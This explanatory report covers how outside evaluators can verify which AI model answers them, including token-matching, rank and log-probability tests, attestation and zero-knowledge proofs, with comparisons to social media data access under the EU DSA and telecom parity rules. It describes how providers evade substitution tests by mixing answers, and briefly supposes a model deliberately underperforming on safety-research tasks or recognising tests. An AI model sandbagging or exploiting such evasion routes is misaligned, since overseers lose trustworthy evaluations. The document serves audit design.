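A developer that wanted its model to appear harmless could connect the evaluator to a weaker model or to a compressed copy of the right one. The evaluator can't see the weights, but models differ in how often they use particular words, and a few hundred answers are often enough to measure the differences. Researchers developed most of the methods for people who rent openly available models, such as Meta's Llama, from hosting companies that could save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Those customers can download the genuine model and compare its answers with the ones they receive. Evaluators of an unreleased model can't download it, which rules out some of the methods and weakens the rest.

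### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model (the reference), collects several answers to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Several answers are needed because a language model picks each token at random from several likely ones, so even the genuine model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

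The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let A be the average likeness of two answers from the service, B the average likeness of two answers from the reference, and C the average likeness of one answer from each. Leaving aside scaling, the test statistic is:

A + B − 2C

If the service runs the genuine model, mixed pairs are as alike as pairs from the same source, and the result is close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions, but mixed pairs agree at only 10. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two piles, recalculates, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ. At this threshold, a service running the genuine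 model would still fail about 5% of the time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt from each side, the test caught compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across cases. It always caught a swap for a model from another family, but it caught the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, much less often.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't show why the answers differed, and a company may have compressed the model to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake.

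Coding and instruction prompts also exposed more services than Wikipedia passages did. An evaluator of dangerous abilities should therefore include some of the real test questions in this check, since a developer could answer everyday prompts with the genuine model and send only the hazardous ones to a different model.

### Swapping only some of the answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can evade such tests by mixing answers from the advertised model and a substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of a large Llama model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged a service that used only the advertised model.

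Other checks that use only text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed copy were right about half the time, no better than chance. When asked for their name, models could at best give their model family, and a hidden instruction could often make them claim to be something else. Benchmarks barely separated the original from the compressed copy either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.

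A substitute that scores close to the original model on an ordinary benchmark can differ from it more on hard problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, compared an advertised model with a cheaper one that the reseller's answers resembled. The two scored within 1.7 percentage points of each other on a science benchmark but 11 points apart on a mathematics competition. Tests for dangerous abilities also tend to use hard problems, so even a close substitute could distort their results.

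*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to make mixing easier to detect. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model, and scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens. If the service runs the genuine model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. Over many prompts, the positions of the service's scores should be spread evenly, and if they cluster, another model is probably answering. Each prompt is used only once and can come from real conversations, which makes the audit hard for the provider to recognise.

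Zhu and colleagues simulated services that took anywhere from none to all of their answers from a substitute model. Averaged over these mixtures, their test detected a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 39% of the time, compared with 21% for the older test. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The researchers didn't try their test against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

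### Why an honest service varies

A service's answers vary even with the random choice of tokens turned off. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests with the randomness off. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, that slight change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that pick. Differences in chips and software have similar effects. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with the randomness off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

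Honest providers may also raise the temperature, penalise repetition or add a standing instruction, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated both earlier tests to accept the genuine model under a range of normal settings. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that swapped 10% of its answers.

Their own method uses a local copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Changing the settings tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising. Across 26 apparently honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

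The failures matter more to an evaluator of new models, because a developer that wanted to weaken an evaluation would probably substitute a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a compressed copy. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the method almost never detected it in long answers, even if a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. Services running 4-bit weights also passed when the answers were short.

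Changes in reasoning settings can also cause false alarms. A method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes, but it flagged 61% of cases in which the same model reasoned for more or less time.

Bugs can resemble partial substitution even more closely. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since early August. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could make the servers drop the most likely next token.

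Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and admitted that its own tests had missed the problem. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. An unlucky evaluator could have found strong statistical evidence of degradation that nobody had intended.

The right model could also deliberately score below its ability, and it would still pass an identity test. If evaluators suspected that a model did worse on tasks that look like safety research, they could give it the same task in two versions, only one of which looks like safety research, and compare the results.

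### Testing a model that nobody else has

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with its own earlier responses, so it needs no separate reference. The evaluator sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between requests, so the evaluator averages them over repeated requests and measures how far the averages have moved. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

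The researchers checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and the other two didn't reply.

An evaluator could repeat the same check throughout a test to learn whether the model changed partway. The check would miss a wrong model supplied from the first day, because it only detects changes. Frequent checks also need a strict threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, daily checks of an unchanged model would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 20 days (1 − 0.95²⁰). Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

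Many providers don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests there. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the weights alters which one is more likely.

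Parikh's method identifies a model from its answers, without weights or log-probabilities. He asked 94 models everyday questions such as "Name a poet" and counted how often each model gave each one-word answer. With 40 answers from an unlabelled model, he could identify it correctly 92.5% of the time. He collected the answers through ordinary paid services, so the method also works for closed models once they are publicly available.

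Parikh then checked 96 services on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to run. One of the other four sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Its replies identified the model as Gemma in two of three attempts, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma's way of splitting text. The hosting company replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report, OpenRouter no longer listed the service.

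In the other three cases, the cause of the mismatch remained uncertain. One service was probably running the right model with its reasoning switched off. Another, Mistral's own API, may have been serving a newer release under an older name, or the right weights with a hidden instruction, but Parikh couldn't tell which. He couldn't identify the last model either.

If a model isn't among the 94, Parikh's method assigns it to its nearest relative among them. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) examined Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, and placed it in the GLM family based on how it split text into tokens. Three days later its developer, Zhipu AI, revealed it as GLM-5.3-Flash. The tokens had identified the family but not the version, which had a new architecture. An evaluator invited by a developer already knows the family and needs to identify the version.

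Two organisations testing the same unreleased model could also send it the same prompts and compare the answers to check whether the developer gave them both the same model. If they repeated the prompts on the public service after launch, a match would be some evidence that they had tested the model customers got, though a closely related model might also match. Fingerprint methods such as the one in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) start with a sample from a deployment the auditor trusts, which is usually unavailable before launch because the only deployment is the one being checked.

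Cost is not the main obstacle, at least at the prices in these studies.

| Method | Compares the service with | Requests per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting matching tokens | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 | Under $1 |
| Ranking among reference answers | 10,000 answers from a local copy | 100 | Mostly local computing |
| Counting surprising answers | Calculations on a local copy | 200 | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one graphics chip |
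| Tracking log-probabilities | The service's own past | One an hour | About $0.14 a year |
| One-word answers | Profiles of 94 public models | 384 | About $0.07 |

### What access to the internals adds

A developer could also run the right model but tamper with what it reports. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a model's internals was decisive for catching a developer that answers one query with the response to another. For this test, they trained 1,500 small classifiers that each took five numbers and answered yes or no. To make a swap hard to spot, the simulated developer chose the closest input that reversed the answer but left the classifier about equally confident.

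Access ranged from the classifier's answer alone, to the raw score behind it, to all three hidden layers. The number of queries per classifier ranged from 1 to 1,400, and the auditor was a neural network with between 500 and 100,000 parameters.

The auditor did no better than guessing when it saw only the yes-or-no answers, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard, so it can reveal that a response belongs to a different input. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100, and a larger network rarely helped.

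Even with these gains, the average with full access is only about 0.69, although that average includes auditors with very few queries. The auditor had also learned from about 1,050 classifiers for which the researchers had labelled every swap, and a real evaluator has no such examples. The study covered only swapped responses. If a developer instead supplied a weaker model together with that model's own internals, its responses would be consistent with those internals, and the evaluator would still need a reference to notice the swap.

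### Proof instead of inference

Statistical tests can only give evidence for or against a substitution. A cooperating developer could prove which model produced an answer, though some methods of proof require far more resources than others.

The easiest step is for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. If the developer gave SecureBio the hash of the "representative launch candidate" and later published the hash of the released model, comparing them would show whether the two models were identical. But the hash alone doesn't show that those weights produced the answers the evaluator received, and if the hashes differ, they don't show whether the change was a minor fix or a new model.

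*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less strict code that similar models would largely share. The developer would also prove, without revealing its private weights, that it had calculated the code from them. Outsiders might then be able to check that a released model is closely related to the one evaluators tested, though closely related models can still differ in what they refuse or how well they perform.

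Secure hardware can link the answers to a specific weights file. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that even the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, a step called attestation. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

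Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip's total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token grew by 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. These slowdowns look acceptable, but the researchers didn't test a model spread across many chips, as the largest ones are. The developer would also have to let somebody inspect the serving software, or the evaluator couldn't know what the signed hash stands for. Godinot and colleagues point out that the evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

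A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that a model with a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. It requires no special chips, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes for each prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

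At five minutes per proof, proving 3,000 answers one after another would take more than ten days. The leading models are probably much larger, so their proofs would take longer. But an evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers after receiving them all, provided the developer had committed to its weights in advance and kept a record of each calculation. If 10% of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none of them, and the 50 proofs would take about four hours.

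An evaluator who holds the weights could use checks that need fewer resources. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare distributions with checks in which both sides know the random seed, the number that determines the model's supposedly random choices. With the seed, the evaluator can rerun the model and check whether it chooses nearly the same tokens. An evaluator with only API access can't do this, but the EU's AI Office could in principle, because its rules let it request the weights.

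All these techniques identify the weights behind an answer, but they can't show that customers will get the same weights. To show that, the developer would also have to produce attestations or proofs for its public service and show that it wasn't sending some traffic elsewhere. Internal use is even harder to cover, because outsiders have no requests of their own to check. The techniques also can't show whether the developer has a stronger model that it didn't submit, or whether the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the highest level of assurance, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

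## What happened when social media companies had to open their data?

Social media companies, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about how their products behave. Facebook and others at first shared data with researchers voluntarily, and since 2023 EU law has required the largest platforms to do so. Researchers found serious gaps in both periods, mostly by comparing the official data with information from other sources.

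### The voluntary years

Facebook's best-known voluntary scheme, Social Science One, gave company data to approved academics. Mark Zuckerberg promoted it in 2018, but Facebook repeatedly delayed the data. Godinot and colleagues list such delays among the practical obstacles to audits. Researchers had been using the data for about two years when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) revealed a major error in it.

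The dataset covered every link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks and reactions. Researchers who had used it explained in an *Addendum to* their own research note that Facebook had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. This probably made the average user look more political. In an invented example, if 20% of the included half and 4% of the missing half clicked on a political link, the data would show 20% when the true figure was 12%.

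The dataset contained 42 trillion numbers, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, but its size didn't help anyone notice the gap. According to Engadget, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook blamed a "technical error", which is plausible because a company trying to hide the omission would be unlikely to have published the report that exposed it. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chairman of Social Science One, still called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community".

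A company can also supply accurate data but change the product during the study. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook tested whether its ranking of posts affected users' political attitudes. One experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, compared the normal ranking with a feed in date order. Other researchers argued in the same journal in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation. If so, the normal feed in the experiment contained less misinformation than usual, and the results may not apply at other times. Facebook had a legitimate reason to reduce misinformation during an election, but the same change made to distort the experiment would have had the same effect on the results.

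Meta, formerly Facebook, could also end voluntary access altogether. In mid-August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread (Punto Informatico's *DSA* gives the date). This was easy to detect, but regulators have been slow to resolve it. The European Commission had opened proceedings in April 2024 that covered the lack of a real-time tool for monitoring elections. That part of the case was still open in late November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

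### Meta's ad library

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported in 2025, based on internal company documents, that Meta had realised Japanese regulators were using the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. One document called their searches a "simple test".

Meta's staff tried to do better on the test by managing what they called the "prevalence perception" of scam ads, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025). They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms.

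The library still correctly showed that those ads were no longer running. But the regulators could only estimate how common scam ads were across the platforms from a small number of searches. Suppose 10,000 scam ads were running and the regulators' searches would have found 500. If Meta deleted only those 500, the regulators would find none, although 95% of the scam ads were still running.

Comparing the library with the live platforms would not have exposed this, since the two matched. The regulators would have needed search terms that Meta couldn't predict, or a random sample of all ads. Godinot and colleagues use the case to argue for audits that hide from the company which questions count. The public learned what Meta had done only because Reuters obtained the documents.

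Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that the company had removed scam ads from the library to mislead anyone, telling Reuters that "to suggest otherwise is disingenuous", as Identity Week reports. Meta also said that the removals were part of genuine enforcement. They did protect some users, because the deleted ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. Stone's explanation is harder to reconcile with the internal phrase "prevalence perception", which suggests that Meta's staff also cared about how common the scams appeared to be.

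Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the strategy "regulatory theatre", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Japan had been considering requiring Meta to verify its advertisers, but didn't impose the rule. The cleaner search results may have contributed to that decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Meta then wrote up the approach in what its documents call a "global playbook".

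### The legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these companies' data:

- **Public data:** Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, researchers can ask a company directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. The company must provide it "without undue delay", and in real time where this is technically possible.
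- **Non-public data:** Under Article 40(4), "vetted researchers", who must meet additional requirements, can apply through a national regulator for internal data. This route opened fully only in October 2025.

Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that researchers seeking public data must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect personal data. Each request must also be necessary and proportionate for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health.

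The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, twice the maximum percentage for obstructing an evaluation under the AI Act. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so Article 40 now applies to an AI product. It's unclear how much public data this will give researchers, since most chatbot conversations are private.

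### What the official channels leave out

Most platforms provide public data through a research API, which answers queries automatically. Researchers need to know what data such an API should return to find out what it omits.

For *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues used the API to look up about 260,000 videos from viewing records that TikTok users had donated for research. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers then scraped the videos' public web pages (collected information from them with automated software). About 36% of the missing videos were no longer public, but anyone could still watch most of the others.

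Some of the gaps came from a fault in how the API handled batches. The researchers had requested videos 100 at a time, and if a batch contained a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes also left out videos that were still public. The researchers recovered about 12,000 videos by repeating the requests in new batches and one at a time. They still had roughly 32,000 to check, and TikTok allowed only 1,000 requests a day, so testing each video individually on two separate days would take 64 days. The rate limit made it harder both to collect the data and to find out why it was incomplete.

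About one in eight of the donated videos was public but missing from the API. TikTok's documentation explained some of these gaps; for example, it said that the API excludes videos from Canada. Other missing videos were advertisements or TikTok's own announcements, including a video by its chief executive with more than 30 million views. The API's error messages didn't distinguish between a deleted video, a deliberate exclusion and a fault. TikTok agreed to discuss the findings but had not publicly explained them when the report appeared.

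The researchers also set up a public dashboard that checks ten of the missing videos every day, so others can see whether a problem affects only their own account. AI evaluators who use the same developer's API could keep a similar record. If they all get the same error at the same hour, the developer probably isn't singling one of them out.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared the data available through research APIs with what a user would have seen. They ran two accounts that posed as ordinary users interested in politics, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. Software recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 posts in total. The researchers then looked for these posts through the official APIs and found about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram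 posts.

The two losses probably had different causes. By early March 2025, only 77% of the TikTok posts were still online, so most of the missing quarter had probably disappeared from TikTok itself. That still matters, because the posts that disappear are often the ones researchers most need to study. At that point, 54% of the political posts remained, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the lost posts had more than a million views. But TikTok can't be blamed for every post its users deleted, and letting researchers keep such posts would raise privacy questions.

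On Instagram, the main cause was a rule Meta chose. For much of the study period, Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, even though Instagram recommended many posts from smaller accounts to users.

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Share of the posts seen by the account that the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Earlier rule | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
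| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

The loss of half the posts on Instagram therefore doesn't reflect Meta's current rule. The table also shows how much a company can change effective access by choosing a definition. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible", so Meta could exclude nearly half of what the account saw and still say it was providing public data.

Researchers got only some of the data attached to the posts they could retrieve. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser with one post, and Meta's API returned 100 of them. An earlier comparison found 32 fields in TikTok's API and 186 on its website. Many of the missing fields may be useless to researchers, but the names of some suggest that they record content warnings or limits on a post's reach. Without those fields, researchers who see that a post spread can't tell whether the platform tried to stop it.

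Meta also limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week. The ten most discussed posts in the study had between about 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so collecting all the comments on the most discussed post would take more than six weeks.

Bekavac and Mayer studied only two accounts, both focused on politics during elections, so the percentages could differ for other users and topics. But the follower rule and the quotas apply to all researchers who use Meta's tool, so those findings are easier to generalise.

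A second source isn't always a reliable check on the first. In *WhichTok?* (2026), Jeon, Moy and colleagues sent matching queries to TikTok's official API and two scraping tools during August 2025. All three returned comprehensive and consistent results for a named user's videos. For keyword and hashtag searches, the official API and the one scraper that could run them returned very different sets of videos, and the sets differed in age and popularity. Nobody outside TikTok has the full collection, so the researchers couldn't tell which set was more representative. Outsiders can use a second source to show that a specific known item is missing, but if two samples differ, either or both may be skewed.

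### Enforcement against Meta, TikTok and X

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have made researchers follow burdensome procedures to request public data, and that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law, according to RTÉ. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, and that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in "direct tension" with EU data protection law.

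Thirteen months later, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on other parts of the case. Meta promised to make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions no commitment on researchers' access.

The Commission went further with X, formerly Twitter. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researcher access, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, tightly limited the amount and duration of access, and banned researchers from collecting public data themselves.

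*Digital Services Act*, from netzpolitik.org, reports that X had approved only about 5% of researchers' applications. It had rejected applicants who couldn't prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers don't have to prove that the data couldn't be used for anything else. It also ruled that taking more than two months over an application counts as undue delay, which gives researchers a deadline to cite.

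Marsh and Seiling point out that X gave approved researchers the equivalent of a commercial package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. This weakened any argument that the data was too sensitive to share. The Commission still found the quotas too low for research, which shows that giving researchers the same access as paying customers isn't always enough.

The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory keeps a tracker to which researchers applying for platform data can send their correspondence with the platforms. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that none of the tracked applicants to X got direct access. X rejected some outright and sent others apparently pre-written questions, sometimes repeatedly over a long period. One applicant might have taken such questions for ordinary caution, but the pattern is easier to see across many cases. The tracker can't give a reliable approval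 rate, because people who had trouble may be more likely to report it.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions, and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

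Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. X also didn't promise to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means, so researchers with permission to collect data could still be blocked.

The audit could miss such problems if the auditor only confirms that X has an application form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see, as the Instagram and TikTok study did. X has some freedom to choose a lenient auditor. In the first round of general audits under the DSA, X received the only critical report and then switched auditors. X has appealed the Commission's decision, and if it wins, the duties behind the plan could change.

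## How do telecoms, electricity and banking regulators detect worse service for outsiders?

A phone company that owns the only local network may have to rent lines to rivals. Electricity utilities must carry competitors' power over their wires, and European banks must let other firms' apps reach their customers' accounts. Each company controls something its rivals need and gains by serving them badly. Regulators in all three industries have tried requiring parity, meaning service as good as the company gives itself or its own customers.

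### When does it pay to serve rivals badly?

Economists call this behaviour non-price discrimination, or "sabotage". *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) models a company that makes an input every firm in a retail market needs and also owns one of those firms. The company charges every firm the same price, but it can use delays or poor quality to impose an extra cost on its rivals, which brings it no revenue.

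Sabotage loses the company some profit on the input, because rivals who sell less also buy less of it. Economides proved that, under standard assumptions about demand and competition, the retail gain is always larger than this loss. In an invented example that follows his formulas, the input costs 10 to make and sells for 20, there is one rival, and neither firm has other costs. The retail price is 90 minus the total number of units the two firms sell.

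| Extra cost imposed on the rival, per unit | Rival's sales | Company's own sales | Retail price | Profit from supplying the rival | Profit from own retail sales | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 6 | 16 | 32 | 42 | 160 | 1,024 | 1,184 |
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Mild sabotage lowers the company's wholesale profit by 40 but raises its retail profit by 124. The company makes the most profit by continuing until the rival leaves the market, and customers pay more at every step.

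The proof takes the price of the input as given. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, studied firms that sell differing products and compete on price. They found that sabotage is profitable only if a regulator holds the input price below what the supplier would choose. A supplier that can set its own price can profit from its rivals through that price, so it has less reason to spoil a service they are paying for. Regulators who keep wholesale prices low to help new competitors may therefore give the supplier more reason to serve those competitors badly.

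AI developers often give evaluators free access, so they have no wholesale profit to lose by degrading it. But evaluators don't compete with them for customers. Developers might instead gain a more reassuring report, which these economic models don't cover.

Parity rules don't remove the motive to harm rivals either. Sappington and Weisman (2005), in *Self-Sabotage*, showed that a company can obey such a rule and still harm its rivals by making the service worse or more expensive for everyone, itself included. This is profitable if it hurts the rivals sufficiently more than the company. In a simple version of their model with one rival, how much more depends on how closely the two firms' products can replace each other. The rival's costs must rise at least 1.32 times as much as the company's own if the products are near substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), and at least 3.5 times as much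 if they are at 0.5.

### Bell Atlantic's bargain in New York

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the old local phone monopolies to open their networks to competitors. In return, the monopolies could apply to sell long-distance calls in their home regions, which the law otherwise barred. Bell Atlantic, the dominant local company in New York, was the first to win approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in December 1999.

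Regulators worried that Bell Atlantic's service to competitors would slip once the company had the approval it wanted. New York's state regulator had designed a plan to prevent this. The law didn't require such plans, but Darr (2001), in *Issues in Post-Entry Performance Planning*, describes them as a touchstone for the FCC's approval of later applications.

According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1999), Bell Atlantic had to report 152 measures of its service to competitors every month, such as how long installations took and how many appointments it missed. Where it did the same job for its own customers, it had to serve competitors equally well. Where it didn't, the regulator set a fixed benchmark. On 122 of the measures, poor results automatically led to credits on competitors' bills, so competitors didn't have to sue.

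The credits could reach $269 million a year, or 36% of what Bell Atlantic had earned from local service in New York in 1998. Critics thought this was too little. The state's attorney general calculated that complying would cost Bell Atlantic $495 million a year, and argued that the penalties should be much larger than that. MCI WorldCom, a rival, estimated that Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year by discriminating against competitors. The FCC replied that the credits didn't have to outweigh the whole gain, because Bell Atlantic also risked lawsuits and a ban on signing up new long-distance customers. Bell Atlantic couldn't recover the credits by raising its regulated prices.

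Bell Atlantic collected the data, but the state regulator's staff recalculated the company's reports from the raw records. MCI WorldCom, a competitor, called this "extremely valuable", while AT&T, another competitor, complained that the recalculation was incomplete.

Before approval, the state also had the consulting firm KPMG test Bell Atlantic's ordering systems by acting as a new phone company and placing orders through a connection that Hewlett-Packard had built. KPMG found numerous faults, which Bell Atlantic fixed before a second round of tests. In August 1999 KPMG concluded that the systems could handle the volume of orders that competitors were reasonably likely to send.

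### Comparing like with like

In the raw figures for June 1999, competitors waited an average of 3.20 days for one common type of order that needed no technician's visit, while Bell Atlantic's own customers waited 1.25 days. Bell Atlantic attributed the gap to competitors entering some orders under the wrong code and ordering more of the services that normally take longer.

The FCC adjusted the figures for both explanations. The June gap shrank from 1.95 days to 0.43, but the August gap only shrank from 0.84 to 0.67. Bell Atlantic's explanations therefore accounted for part of the gap, but about half a day remained unexplained over the summer. The FCC weighed this remaining gap with the rest of the evidence and still approved the application.

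Even a fair company's averages differ from month to month by chance, so the plan used a statistical test. It divides the gap between the two averages by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = gap ÷ (s × √(1/number of competitors' orders + 1/number of own orders))

Here s is the standard deviation of waiting times among the company's own customers, a measure of how much those times vary. If competitors get worse service and z exceeds 1.645, the difference is statistically significant. A company that gives equal service will fail about 5% of such tests.

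Suppose waiting times have a standard deviation of 4 days, and competitors wait 0.6 days longer on average. With 10,000 of the company's own orders and 100 from competitors, z is about 1.5 and the company passes, but if competitors place 400 orders, z is about 2.9 and it fails.

A textbook test would also include the variation in competitors' waiting times, but Bell Atlantic's competitors proposed leaving it out. If it were included, erratic service to competitors, quick one day and very late the next, would increase the expected random variation and make the gap harder to detect. For averages based on fewer than 30 orders, Bell Atlantic agreed to switch to a permutation test, which shuffles orders between the two groups much as Gao and colleagues' test shuffles a language model's answers.

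Regulators also had to weigh the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing real discrimination. In the example with 100 orders from competitors, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a true gap of 0.6 days only about 44% of the time. AT&T wanted to allow a 15% rate, which would raise detection to about 68%. The FCC kept the 5% rate, saying that AT&T hadn't provided enough evidence that 15% would balance the two risks. The California Public Utilities Commission later found that even with a 10% false alarm rate, its tests were much more likely to miss real discrimination than to raise a false alarm.

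With thousands of tests, false alarms become routine. *On the design of performance measurement plans in the telecommunications industry* (Wood and Sappington, 2004) examines a similar plan in Michigan. In January 2003, the phone company SBC faced 5,311 parity tests covering its service to 126 competitors. If it had treated everyone equally, it would still have failed about 266 tests by chance.

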